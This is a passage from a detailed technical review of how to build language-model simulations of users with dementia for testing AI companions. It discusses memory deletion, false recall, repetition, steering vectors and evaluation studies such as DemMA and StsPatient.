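| Retelling a story | The memory of having told it | The story, and something that brings it to mind |
| False recall | The correct version | A wrong version that she takes for a memory |

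Deletion handles only the middle column. For the retold story, deleting the visit doesn't remove the right item, because she has to forget telling it on Monday but still remember the story itself.

A user's words may not show whether she knows that she forgets. In *Sometimes it feels like thinking in syrup*, an interview study of people with young-onset dementia, one man says he gets annoyed when he notices that he is repeating himself, but pretends not to notice so that other people won't realise he is aware of it. In a transcript, he would look the same as someone who didn't know he was repeating himself. Other participants often told new acquaintances about their dementia to reduce embarrassment later.

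A companion that says "You've already asked me that" would shame this man, while the woman might think the companion was mistaken. A simulated user therefore needs separate settings for whether she knows that she forgets and whether she says so.

### People misremember where models leave things out

Leong and colleagues compared 27 models with 201 adults on the same short passages and found that limiting a model's memory produces gaps much more readily than false memories.

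They invented an astronomical object, a fabric, a fruit and a martial art, so that no participant could already know about them. The fruit, called a mirelon, has yellow flesh coloured by a pigment called nivellin. Participants heard one recording about each subject, which they could not pause or replay, and then answered five questions. Each question offered four statements and "none of the above". An answer counted as correct only if the participant ticked every true statement and no false ones, so random ticking would be right about one time in 16.

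Each passage had four versions. One stated five facts once and added filler. Another restated each fact immediately in different words, and a third restated each fact twice. The fourth stated the facts once, then described something similar, such as another fruit with its own pigment. Every participant heard each version once, on a different topic each time.

People answered 46.7 per cent of the questions exactly right. Restating the information once raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, because people ticked 73 per cent of the true statements instead of 63 per cent. Competing information about a second fruit lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, because people ticked 14.4 per cent of the false statements instead of 10.9 per cent.

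Mistaken beliefs were common even without competing information. Across all versions, 28.7 per cent of people's answers included at least one false statement. When "none of the above" was correct, people answered correctly only about a third of the time, compared with 67 per cent on other questions with a single correct option.

The models received transcripts instead of recordings. When they could read the passage while answering, they were too accurate, and neither restatement nor competing information made much difference. Leong and colleagues then tested the Compactor, Balog and Bakken's four-fact simulator and a 60-word summary. Each method matched people's overall accuracy with some models and settings. Random dropout, in which the model lists twelve facts and the software keeps four at random, came closest to reproducing how restatement and competition affect people.

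#### Why random deletion matches the averages

The likely explanation, which the study didn't test, is that restating a fact gives it more chances to be kept, while facts about a second fruit take up places on the list and leave fewer for the first. If the software keeps four facts out of twelve without regard to their meaning, a fact that appears once on the list survives a third of the time. If the passage restates the fact and the model lists both versions, at least one survives 58 per cent of the time.

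Random deletion does not reproduce which questions people find hard, because it is as likely to drop the colour of the skin as the name of the pigment. People found the same questions hard whichever version they heard. When Leong and colleagues repeatedly split the listeners into two random groups, question difficulty typically correlated at 0.94 between the groups. The table shows how question difficulty correlated between people and four of the models.

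| Model | Whole passage in context | Compactor | Summary | Four facts chosen by the model | Four facts kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.17 |

The highest figure for any of the 27 models was 0.58, for the small Qwen3 4B with random dropout. Limiting the memory of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Sol worsened their agreement with people, even though it reduced their excessive accuracy.

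Apart from the smallest models, the simulators rarely ticked false statements. Instead, they left true ones unticked, or chose "none of the above" when a correct statement was on the list. Competing information made people tick more false statements but made the typical model tick fewer true ones. Models with two to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, made mistakes more like people's.

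Suppose the companion tells the woman together that her daughter is coming on Thursday at three and the hairdresser on Friday at two. On this evidence, a person might come to believe that her daughter is coming on Friday. A simulated user with four notes would more probably forget one of the appointments. The developer might then conclude that the companion should repeat the appointments, when mentioning them separately would work better.

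The figures don't apply to dementia. The listeners were adults in the United States, recruited online, who answered immediately after short factual passages, and the study included no conversation. Some of their errors may have come from hearing unfamiliar names instead of reading them. In the version with one restatement, the restatement replaced the filler, so part of the 10.6-point gain may have come from listeners having less to ignore.

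A classic word-list test shows a similar difference between people and models. Participants study words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", all related to "sleep", which is not on the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) cites a finding that people wrongly recognise the missing word 70 per cent of the time. The larger models it tested did not make this mistake in the way people do. A developer who wants false recall will probably have to build it into the simulator.

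### What false recall looks like in Alzheimer's disease

False recall can be worse for a person than forgetting. A woman who falsely remembers taking her tablets won't ask whether she has, as she might if she were unsure, so she may skip a dose. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) describes such skipped doses as a daily worry for carers.

Their review describes many errors patients made about where a memory came from. Patients had trouble remembering who had told them a fact, in which room they had seen something, and whether they had performed an action or only imagined it. In an experiment by O'Connor and colleagues, imagining an action in a second session made patients more likely to believe that they had performed it in the first. If a companion asks the woman to picture her daughter arriving and putting the kettle on, she might later remember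 the visit as having happened. This is a guess, since the experiment used small actions such as folding paper, but tests with a simulated user that only loses items could not reveal such a problem.

The evidence doesn't support adding false memories everywhere. On word lists like the one about sleep, Evrard and colleagues found that patients produced more false words than healthy older people did, but only when the most closely related words came last. Gilet and colleagues found that patients produced fewer false words than healthy older people.

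Clinicians distinguish false recall provoked by a question from spontaneous false recall. El Haj and colleagues describe a study in which nursing and medical staff reported spontaneous false recall only occasionally in patients with Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous false recall was related to how well patients were oriented in time. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* adds that false recall is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. The simulated woman should therefore make most of her false statements in answer to questions, and a simulated user with frontotemporal dementia should probably make more false statements than she does.

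One theory in the same paper is that false recall, particularly the spontaneous kind, consists of real memories displaced in time. This suggests that the software can produce a false memory by changing the date of a real event, such as moving a visit from last spring to yesterday, instead of asking the model to make something up. The false memory will fit her life, and the scorer can trace it to its source.

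#### Defending a false memory

*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of confabulation, describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. He knows he is married and has four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He believes both answers, so he isn't lying.

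The simulated woman may need to do the same. If the companion tells her that the visit is on Thursday and her memory store has Friday, she could answer that her daughter rang last night to change the day. If a simulated user gives way at the first correction, the developer can't see whether the companion would argue, agree or drop the subject. But the phone call is a new false statement that the software didn't plan. The test's record should include it, and the developer has to decide whether she still believes it the next day.

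#### False recall or model invention

Models also make things up when the persona leaves something out. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports on 16 interviews with simulated patients. One patient, whose profile didn't mention past therapy, said in one session that they had had psychotherapy and denied it in two others.

These contradictions resemble those of someone with dementia, but the simulated patient had no relevant memory stored, and the model invented a different answer each time. Re-running Tuesday's session from the same store can help to distinguish a false memory from an invention. A false memory in the store should usually recur in each run, whereas an invention may change. Because the model may also repeat the same invention, the scorer should also check whether the statement is in the store.

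### Patient simulators that screen out errors

Papers on recent patient simulators acknowledge that patients misremember, but several treat a false statement as a fault in the simulation. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that patients merge separate episodes of illness and recall events that never happened. Its simulated patients give vague or confused answers about when symptoms began, and the simulator then checks every reply for false medical claims.

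VeriSim's check splits a reply into separate claims and compares each with a medical database and the patient's record. If a patient with no history of diabetes mentions taking a diabetes pill, the software rejects the reply and has the model write another. This makes sense because VeriSim is meant to measure how much worse medical models diagnose patients who communicate poorly. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points. If the patients' facts had also changed, nobody could have said how much of that fall was due to communication.

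*MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric setting, also counts a statement as a hallucination if it goes beyond the patient's health record. The woman who remembers having tea with her daughter yesterday would fail quality control under either system.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) allows more variety. It simulates patients who are learning about their care before leaving hospital, and gives each one poor, partial or accurate recall of their medical history. This recall setting also determines whether the patient fills gaps with approximations or admits to being unsure. The setting covers two of the four responses, but only within one conversation.

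Simulators of cognitive impairment may also favour admitted uncertainty. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its simulator with an adapted role-playing system, whose rules for memory problems include saying "not sure" rather than making up a confident answer. The paper's own simulator changes the model's internal numerical states as it writes. In the paper's example, a therapist asks about a pill organiser, and the patient sounds more doubtful as the severity rises, until the replies break into fragments. This could help a therapist practise with a confused patient, but a companion also has to deal with users who are confidently wrong.

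A dementia test could use VeriSim's check but compare the woman's statements about her life with her altered store instead of the truth. If the store has Friday, the check would accept "Friday" and reject "Saturday" because the model invented it.

### Repeating a question and copying a phrase

A language model can repeat itself without simulating any memory loss. In *Depression Diagnosis Dialogue Simulation*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play patients and psychiatrists in interviews about depression. They noticed that the models tended to copy the form and content of earlier exchanges, which sometimes kept a conversation stuck on one topic.

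In their example, the patient says that recently they have become less socially active and feel lonely. The patient's next reply also begins with "Recently" and repeats both complaints. The psychiatrist repeats itself too, thanking the patient for sharing in both turns. Lan and colleagues give this as a case study and don't report how often it happened. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so newer ones may repeat themselves less.

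The woman asks about Thursday again because she has lost the earlier exchange, while the model repeats a phrase because the earlier exchange is still in its context. A measure of topic similarity, like the one Yamada and colleagues used on telephone calls, would count both as repetition.

Quality control may also confuse them. In DischargeBench, a supervising model discards a patient's turn if it finds a severe fault, such as a repetition loop that the patient can't get out of. Jang and colleagues rate conversations as more natural if they contain no repetition, and Zhang and colleagues take marks off for "obvious repetitive or templated patterns" that sound unnatural. These rules are useful against copying, but in a dementia test they could remove the behaviour under study or lower the companion's score because the user repeated herself. *DemMA* makes the related criticism that earlier patient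 simulators under-represent repetition and contradictory recall because they assume that the patient is cognitively stable.

#### Removing the earlier wording

A developer can test for copying by changing the context. Suppose the simulated woman asks "When is my daughter coming?" at 2:05, the companion answers, and she asks again in the same words at 2:20. The developer goes back to the moment before the second question and generates her next few replies fifty times from each of these contexts:

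| Context | What a result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The transcript as it was | How often she repeats the question normally |
| The same transcript without the first question, the answer or any later mention of either | If she now seldom asks, the model was probably copying |
| The same transcript with the first question reworded | If her second question follows the new wording, the model is copying the phrase |

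If she asks in 30 of the fifty runs with the full transcript and in 28 without the earlier exchange, copying can't explain much of the repetition. If she asks in only 4 without that exchange, copying probably explains most of it.

The second context removes the answer along with the question, so even a user with a perfect memory might ask when her daughter is coming. The developer should run the same contexts with a simulated user who has no memory loss. If that user repeats the question just as often when given the full transcript, the repetition comes from the model and has little to do with dementia.

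Copying between sessions is easier to prevent. If Tuesday's session starts in a new call and the store contains facts instead of quotations, the model has no earlier wording to copy. But the repetition can return if the persona includes sample sentences for the woman to say.

### Three ways to make her ask again

#### At set intervals

The simplest method is a script that makes the woman ask about the visit every four minutes. This is close to the rate the carer reports in *Caregivers' Experience of Caring for a Family Member with Alzheimer's Disease*, which is eight questions in half an hour. Every version of the companion then gets the same number of questions, which helps to check whether its eighth answer is as patient as its first.

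The script asks the next question at the same moment whether the companion calms the woman and puts a reminder on its screen or snaps at her, so it can't show whether an answer helped. The question may also come immediately after the answer, or interrupt a story she was enjoying. A companion could even learn to expect the question every four minutes, which it couldn't do with a real user.

#### By chance

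The software can instead decide at random, before each of her replies, whether she asks the question. With a 10 per cent chance per reply and 20 replies in a conversation, she asks twice on average and not at all in 12 per cent of conversations. This makes the timing less predictable, and a developer can adjust the rate to match carers' reports.

Independent draws don't produce realistic bursts. If she asked an average of five times a day, at random moments over sixteen waking hours, she would ask eight times within half an hour on fewer than one day in a hundred million. The person whose carer counted eight may ask far more often than that, but a higher rate alone would spread the extra questions over the whole day. The software could make another question more likely for a while after each one, though somebody would have to choose by how much and for how long. The companion's answers would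 affect the repetition only if the software made the chance depend on them too.

#### From a lost record and a lasting concern

The third method gives the woman a reason to ask. Her store keeps a concern, such as wanting to be ready if someone comes, while the answer fades or disappears. She asks when the concern is on her mind and she can't find the answer.

Reeve and colleagues give some support for including the concern. They cite a brain-scan study in which repeated questioning was associated with greater blood flow in a region where patients with severe memory loss tend to have less. They take this as a sign that memory loss alone doesn't explain the questions. Anxiety, the other cause they discuss, also fits, since people who ask repeatedly often repeat fears and complaints about their health too.

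With this method, the companion can change how often the simulated user asks. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that she has forgotten the answer and, if she has, a 0.5 chance that worry leads her to ask. She then asks in 35 per cent of conversations. If the companion's reassurance lowers the chance that worry leads her to ask from 0.5 to 0.2, she asks in 14 per cent, even though her memory is no better.

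That advantage also comes with an assumption, because a rule that reassurance reduces worry will make reassuring companions do well in the test. Nobody has measured how long reassurance lasts in someone who soon forgets receiving it, so the developer should also run the test with a worry that reassurance doesn't reduce.

The rule also misses people who ask only to be sure, as some do in *Daily time management in dementia*. A strong concern should therefore sometimes lead to a question even when the answer is still in the store. For her to ask twice in one session, the software has to remove the answer from her context during the session, or she could read it in the transcript.

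Retold stories need a different rule, because the vicar's shoes don't worry her and she isn't missing any information. The software can keep the story permanently, drop the record that she told it, and set a probability that she tells it whenever the conversation turns to her daughter or to baking. If difficulty in holding back a response contributes to repeated stories, as Reeve and colleagues suggest, that probability should be higher for a simulated user who finds this harder, even if her memory is no worse.

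A script is enough to test a companion's patience with repeated questions. To test whether the companion reduces them, the developer needs a simulated user with an underlying concern and a lost record of the earlier conversation, because scripted and purely random questions come at the same rate whatever the companion does.

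## Sounding forgetful and lacking the memory

A simulated user may fail to mention the daughter's visit because the model has the visit in its context but writes a vague reply that omits it, or because the model has no access to the visit at all. Hesitation, vagueness and lost words are impairments of speech, and a person can have them while her memory is intact. When her access to memory is impaired, the fact is unavailable to her, however well she talks.

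Suppose the companion asks the woman on Tuesday what she is doing on Thursday. She could give any of these answers:

| | She remembers the visit | She has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speech | "My daughter's coming at three." | "Nothing much. I might do some gardening." |
| Impaired speech | "It's, um, she's coming. My girl. At three." | "Thursday... oh, I don't know. The, um... no." |

The companion needs to tell her about the visit again only if she has forgotten it. The companion could easily miss the problem in her answer about gardening, because nothing in her speech suggests that she has forgotten a fact.

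Researchers have mostly evaluated dementia simulators by asking raters how the replies sound. To tell whether a simulated user lacks a memory, a developer also has to check what information the model could access when it generated the reply.

### Which memories reach the reply

*DemMA* describes a simulator that makes a separate decision about which memories the patient can use. The memory layer of each persona contains a life history and a record of recent days and weeks. To generate training conversations, the researchers used five agents, each of which is a language model with one task:

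1. The memory agent reads the persona and decides which kinds of memory are available, such as recent events, distant events or general knowledge, and whether hints help.
2. The planning agent outlines what the patient will talk about and how the patient's mood will change.
3. The writing agent turns the plan into a reply.
4. The labelling agent adds movements, facial expressions and sounds.
5. The checking agent scores the turn, and the software generates it again if the score is too low.

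According to the paper's formulas, the writing agent receives the plan and the available memories, but not the full persona. If the memory agent rules out recent events, the writing agent should therefore not have Monday's conversation when it writes Tuesday's reply. This impairs access to the memory, but incompletely, because the planning agent receives the full persona. A plan such as "she doesn't recall that her daughter is coming on Thursday" would reveal the visit to the writing agent.

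The memory agent's decision also depends only on the persona. Its formula doesn't include the date or what the patient has just heard, so the woman would have the same access to a piece of news after an hour as after a week.

#### From five agents to one model

Running five agents for every reply is slow, so the researchers used distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the output of a larger system. They annotated each patient turn with reasoning about the caregiver's intention, the patient's feelings and which memories were available. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to write this reasoning, then the patient's words, and to predict the accompanying actions.

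Distillation makes the simulator faster but removes the separation between the agents, because one model now does the reasoning and writes the reply in a single pass. If its reasoning names the visit as something the patient can't remember, the visit is in the context when the model writes her reply. The model may have learned to leave such facts out of the reply, but it still has access to them.

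The training data also contain a lot of impaired speech. The 2,709 conversations average 5.9 turns and never exceed eight. Across roughly 16,000 patient turns, the labelling agent marked hesitation, such as "um" or "uh", 13,703 times. If it used the label at most once per turn, the patients hesitate in about six of every seven turns. A model trained on these conversations will probably hesitate whether or not it has the fact it is asked for.

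#### Dropping the older turns

*An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* limits the model's access to the conversation more simply. The simulator's users play a caregiver helping a person with Alzheimer's disease with everyday tasks such as brushing their teeth or taking medicine. GPT-5-mini plays the person and receives only the recent turns of the conversation, so it can't use anything said earlier unless someone has repeated it in those turns.

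The researchers introduced the window to keep the prompt short and control the model, and they do not present it as a simulation of memory loss. They describe using the same kind of window at every stage of dementia, so a simulated person in the early stage would lose as much of the conversation as one in the late stage. Each session lasts at most ten turns, and nothing carries over to another day.

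At every turn, the prompt also gives the model the current and next steps of the task, which the person might not know. A model simulating someone who has lost track of how to take her tablets would therefore still be given the next step.

### Steering a model towards forgetful speech

Zhang and colleagues change the model's internal calculations rather than its context. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it layer by layer before choosing the next token. Their simulator, StsPatient, adds a steering vector, which is a list of the same length, to the hidden state to push the model towards a certain behaviour. It has separate vectors for problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social understanding.

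To build each vector, the researchers had GPT-5 write 1,000 contrasting pairs. Some pairs contain two instructions, one to act as a patient with memory loss and one to act as a healthy person. Others contain two answers to the same question, such as a muddled guess about breakfast and a clear statement that it was oatmeal. The researchers subtracted the hidden states for the healthy version from those for the impaired version, averaged the differences and scaled the result to a length of 1.

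When the simulated patient speaks, the software makes a random draw at every token:

h′ = h + z × α × v

Here h is the hidden state before the change and h′ is the state after it. The steering vector is v, and α sets its strength. The software adds the vector when z is 1, which happens with probability s, the severity setting, and leaves it out when z is 0. The main memory tests used an α of 2.0 and an s of 0.3, so in a 20-token reply the software would add the vector at six tokens on average.

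Earlier methods controlled severity by changing α, the strength of the push, which is hard to do smoothly because a weak push has no visible effect and a strong one makes the text incoherent. At a strength of 6 or more, a simulated patient's answer about pills broke down into fragments such as "fridge fridge". StsPatient keeps α at the lowest value that makes the impairment visible without breaking the text, and varies only how often it applies the push.

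This gave good control over how impaired the patients seemed. When people ranked three conversations, with mild, moderate and severe settings, by severity, they got the whole order right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a method that varies the strength and 17 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers left gaps between the three ranges of s, which made the levels easier to tell apart.

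The setting is not a clinical score. Zhang and colleagues warn that 0.5 does not mean moderate impairment, and suggest that clinicians calibrate the range for each kind of problem.

#### What the raters recognised

The simulated patients also had ten-turn conversations with a therapist played by GPT-5. Human raters read a sample of these conversations and either named up to two problems the patient showed or judged the patient healthy. They named the intended problem in 84 per cent of StsPatient's conversations, compared with 68 per cent for the best prompted simulators.

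The table gives the results for each problem. StsPatient ran on Qwen3-8B, while both comparison systems used GPT-5. The direct prompt only described the problem. Roleplay-doh, which turns expert feedback into written rules, also checked each reply against them.

| Intended problem | StsPatient | Direct prompt | Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
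| Processing speed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Social understanding | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

StsPatient's advantage did not extend to memory, where human raters scored an ordinary prompt just as highly. Each score for a single problem comes from only about ten conversations, so small differences between scores mean little. A model judge, o4-mini, did find an advantage on memory, scoring StsPatient 0.76 and Roleplay-doh 0.62.

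The raters were five graduate students who prepared by reading about the five problems. They also played the therapist in a second set of conversations, but none rated a conversation they had taken part in. Zhang and colleagues took the five problems from a 2023 review of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia. The categories may also apply to dementia, but recognising them in a simulated patient doesn't show that it resembles someone with Alzheimer's disease.

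Raters also mistook memory problems for reasoning problems at a rate of 0.22. This matters for a companion because the two call for different help. A woman who can't work out whether she has time to bake before three needs someone to go through the afternoon with her. If she has forgotten that her daughter is coming, she needs to hear about the visit first.

#### The facts stay in the context

In StsPatient, the model can still read everything the patient seems to forget. Its training examples for memory cover three kinds of failure: the patient forgets part of an instruction, forgets something the doctor said a few turns earlier, or can't give a personal detail that is in the profile. In one example, a man called Gene was diagnosed a year ago according to his profile, but the impaired answer is that it may have been a few months ago.

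The vector therefore captures the difference between using a fact in the context and seeming unable to use it. Like an instruction to forget, it discourages the model from using information it still has, but it acts inside the model instead of through the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the model what a meaningless symbol stood for while adding the memory vector, and the model answered "blurred out". They take this as evidence that the vector represents the idea of a memory deficit. The answer also suggests that the vector makes everything hazier rather than picking out particular memories.

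Their example about a pill organiser doesn't test memory across sessions. The therapist asks whether the patient has followed the advice from their last visit, but the simulation contains no earlier visit for the patient to remember or forget. The profiles leave out medical information, so the organiser and the instruction sheet on the fridge probably enter the conversation only through the therapist's question. With the severity at zero, the supposedly healthy patient still confirms having used both. At 0.8, the patient is confused about the organiser but seems to remember "the fridge thing".

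Steering towards slow speech can also change what the patient claims. When the researchers asked the same question with only the processing-speed vector applied, the patient hesitated but also admitted that it hadn't kept the sheet on the fridge. They interpret this as a mild memory problem that follows from slower thinking. But this is a single example, and the difference could equally be ordinary variation between two generated replies. A developer who wants a simulated user with slow speech and a good memory would need to check that the facts stay the same.

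#### Could steering produce forgetting between sessions?

Zhang and colleagues open their published paper with an illustration in which a mildly impaired patient asks, "Did we meet yesterday or Tuesday?" Testing a problem like that requires simulating the user over at least two sessions.

If a developer carries Monday's transcript into Tuesday's context and switches on the memory vector, the woman may sound unsure about Thursday. But the software makes new random draws for every reply, so she can later reveal something she avoided before. As with repeated hints, a companion could then appear to have helped her remember when it had only kept asking.

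The developer could increase s each day after Monday. That would make her vaguer about the visit, but also about the headmistress and the vicar's shoes, because the same vector applies to the whole reply. To keep her old memories clear, the software would have to identify which memory each question is about and set s accordingly before she answers.

It might be possible to build a vector for the visit alone, using pairs of replies in which one uses the visit and the other doesn't. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. It would require a new vector for every fact the woman might forget, so deleting the item from her memory store is much easier.

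Steering is more useful after the deletion. The store can determine which facts the woman remembers on Tuesday, while the vector makes her speech more or less impaired. Even then, the vector may change how aware she seems of her memory loss. Its training examples include patients who admit they can't remember, so it could make her say "I'm not sure" when she is supposed to be confident and wrong. A developer might need separate vectors for admitting a gap and for losing words.

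The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies don't normally give when they offer a model only through an online service. The researchers used it on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, which a developer can run locally.

### Experts and model judges

Five dementia experts and three language models scored the *DemMA* simulator from 0 to 5. One of the scores, memory rationality, measures whether forgetting, repetition and responses to hints follow the patient's memory profile. The researchers compared the full simulator with three simpler versions.

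| Version | Experts | GPT-5.2-pro | Gemini-2.5-pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only, no dementia | 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| Prompt that describes the symptoms | 2.0 | 2.78 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| Trained on the patients' words only | 3.0 | 2.78 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Full simulator | 3.5 | 4.44 | 4.12 | 4.25 |

The experts scored memory no higher when the prompt described the symptoms than when it left them out. Training on the generated conversations raised their scores by a full point, which was most of the improvement. Adding the written reasoning and the actions raised them by another half point. In the scores from all three model judges, that last step added a point or more.

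*DemMA* concludes that model judges are reliable for comparing simulators but overrate the best ones. Even the comparisons aren't always reliable. When judging how well the patient's actions fitted the words, the experts preferred the version trained only on words, by 4.0 to 3.5, while GPT-5.2-pro preferred the full simulator.

Model judges may be generous because they can easily check a reply against a written profile, whereas experts can also compare it with real patients. If the profile says a patient has poor recent memory and the reply is "I can't quite recall", a judge can mark the reply as consistent, but it can't tell from the words alone whether the simulator had the fact.

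The experts had the same difficulty, since they too saw only the conversations. Their scores for each type of dementia suggest that the patients' speech may have affected how the experts judged their memory. The two highest scores for memory, 4.4 and 4.0, went to conditions that mainly affect language. Early Alzheimer's disease, in which memory loss is usually the central problem, received 3.4. It may also be easier to simulate memory convincingly when the condition impairs it less.

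#### What experts complained about

Participants rated the realism of the daily-activities simulator from 1 to 5 after each of its 112 turns. The average rating stayed between about 3.5 and 4 as the sessions went on. The 14 participants, half of them clinicians, commented on 20 of the turns, mostly ones they had rated poorly. The researchers sorted the comments into six types of failure, and a comment could belong to more than one type.

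| Failure | Commented turns | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible steps in the task | 9 | 2.67 |
| Behaviour that doesn't match the stage | 5 | 3.00 |
| Too little resistance | 5 | 2.80 |
| Unnatural language | 5 | 3.00 |
| Behaviour that doesn't fit the care setting | 4 | 2.00 |
| Should need more prompting | 4 | 3.75 |

The most common type of complaint included simulated people planning several steps ahead when their dementia should have prevented it. The prompt gives the model the next step of the task, so the model may be retaining too much of the procedure rather than too much of the conversation. Asking it to speak less fluently wouldn't fix this. The researchers propose limiting each reply to the current or next step, but a developer could also leave the next step out of the prompt until the caregiver mentions it.

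Complaints about the care setting were rarer but came with the lowest ratings. In one case, the simulated person behaved as if their medicines were in their own room, although assisted-living homes usually store them centrally. A rater could easily mistake this factual error for a symptom.

The typical session lasted six turns and nobody met the same simulated person on a second day, so the lack of a category for remembering an earlier conversation doesn't show that the simulator handled it well. The average rating may also be too high for longer conversations, since participants could stop when a conversation no longer seemed plausible.

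### When a longer biography brings more false memories

Pérez Elvira, Oltra Cucarella and colleagues tested access more directly in *Architectural Constraints in LLM-Simulated Cognitive Decline*. They changed what GPT-4o-mini's context contained and checked whether its memory changed too. The paper appears to come from the peer-reviewed journal *AI*, and Zenodo, a repository for research files, hosts a copy.

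In the first experiment, the model simulated ten healthy older people, ten with mild cognitive impairment and ten with Alzheimer's disease. Each simulated person took a set of tests in conversation, including recall, naming and storytelling. Scores worsened from group to group on eight of the thirteen measures. The simulated patients with Alzheimer's disease had much poorer episodic memory and told shorter stories.

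The second experiment gave the simulated patients with Alzheimer's disease either a short prompt, a detailed biography or a few examples to imitate. Storytelling and verbal fluency changed greatly with the prompt, but recall and the number of digits the patients could repeat did not change significantly. Pérez Elvira and colleagues conclude that these memory deficits come from the model's structure and are not just role-play.

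The design does not establish that. The model played a patient with Alzheimer's disease under all three prompts, so the constant role may explain why its memory stayed equally poor. Wang and colleagues found that even small models could repeat twenty digits when the prompt didn't ask them to imitate a person, which makes a structural limit on such short lists unlikely. With only ten simulated patients in a group, a non-significant result also doesn't rule out a real difference. To separate the effect of the role from that of the structure, the researchers would need to give the same model the same tests without a diagnosis, and then with the material removed from its context.

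The groups were also suspiciously distinct, with a difference in episodic memory of 4.71 standard deviations between the healthy and Alzheimer's groups. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the two distributions overlap by less than 2 per cent. Ten runs of one model may vary far less than ten people do, so a very small p-value is little evidence of how well the simulation would represent a population.

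The detailed biography increased intrusions (recalled items that were not in the material) by 343 per cent. Extra details about the woman's life could therefore end up in her account of Monday's conversation. She might tell the companion that they had discussed her first headmistress when they had talked only about the visit. Such apparent false recall depends on how much the developer wrote about her, so simulated users with long biographies are likely to make different errors from those with short ones for that reason alone.

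### Finding a fact behind the hesitation

A developer can test whether a vague reply hides a fact by giving the simulated user two answers to choose from. After she says she doesn't know about Thursday, the software asks copies of her, as in the probes for leaks, whether her daughter is coming on Tuesday or Thursday. If the copies don't answer, it asks them to guess.

Some models may name one day more often than the other, so the visit should be on Tuesday in half the runs and on Thursday in the rest. With 50 runs, a simulated user who lacks the fact should be right about 25 times, and anything from 18 to 32 is compatible with guessing. If she is right 45 times, the fact is still in her context or somewhere else the model can read.

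A score well below 25 would also show that the model has access to the memory, since it needs some information about the right day to choose the wrong one in 45 of 50 runs. A prompt or steering vector that pushes the model away from correct answers could produce such a score. A rater who reads only the conversations might think the simulated user is severely forgetful.

If the simulated user also guesses at chance between her real occupation, which she should still know, and an invented one, the simulator is probably suppressing all of her memories. A developer can run the questions at several severity settings to see whether a higher setting removes access to a memory or only makes the replies vaguer.

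### The objection about stereotypes

People with dementia may object that these simulators reduce a diagnosis to a set of mannerisms. A language model wrote StsPatient's contrasting examples and DemMA's conversations, so both simulators can reproduce common ideas about how a confused old person talks. Every patient simulated with the resulting vector or trained model may then reflect those same ideas.

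DemMA's personality layer adds to this concern. DemMA argues that dementia changes personality in ways that follow the underlying disease, and it derives each patient's tendencies from the type of dementia to avoid medically implausible characters. But people with the same diagnosis had different personalities before they became ill, and a companion that gets to know them has to respond to those differences.

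Evaluation can also favour exaggerated symptoms. Medical students and dementia experts could usually identify the type of dementia from *DemMA*'s short conversations, and StsPatient's recognition score rises when raters spot the intended problem. Real symptoms may not be so obvious in six or ten turns. A simulated woman who chats normally and has forgotten only the news of Thursday's visit would score badly on such a measure, though the simulation might be accurate.

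*DemMA* acknowledges that its output may oversimplify dementia or portray it with bias. It cites the clinical basis of its personas and the experts' checks, and calls for audits across demographic groups and kinds of interaction. The experts' checks could remove implausible patients, but the remaining patients might still be too similar to one another.

The questionnaire Zhang and colleagues used to score authenticity and training value addresses exaggeration, with one item on whether the patient expresses difficulties naturally instead of theatrically and another on whether some abilities remain intact. However, at high severity their vector for social understanding produced insults, including a remark about the therapist's "stupid face". The researchers recommend filters, human oversight and lower severity settings. These measures protect readers but don't make hostility a fair portrayal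 of severe impairment.

The researchers who built the daily-activities simulator warn that stereotyped behaviour could lead to robots that do well in simulation but fail in real care. They rely on expert feedback to prevent this, and some of it helps, such as the advice to avoid infantilising words. But experts also wanted more resistance, and the researchers propose making refusal more likely in the moderate and late stages. If applied to every simulated patient, this change would replace a patient who always complies with one who is often difficult. None of these papers describes asking people with dementia to judge how the simulators portray them.

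If a simulator follows the stereotype and makes every user who has forgotten something say "um", a developer may build a companion that treats hesitation as a sign of forgetting. The companion would then repeat its explanation of a visit to a woman who remembers it but speaks slowly, and fail to explain it to a woman who has forgotten it but talks fluently about her gardening.

To catch this fault, the developer can set speech and access separately and run the companion with all four combinations from the table at the start of this section. If the companion repeats the news to 80 per cent of hesitant users and 20 per cent of fluent ones, whether or not the visit is still in their store, it is responding to how they talk.

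## Drift, daily fluctuation and decline

Suppose the daughter's visit is ten days away, and the simulated woman has asked about it every day for a week. On the eighth day, the companion asks if she would like to know anything. "No, thank you, dear," she says. "I think I've got everything I need."

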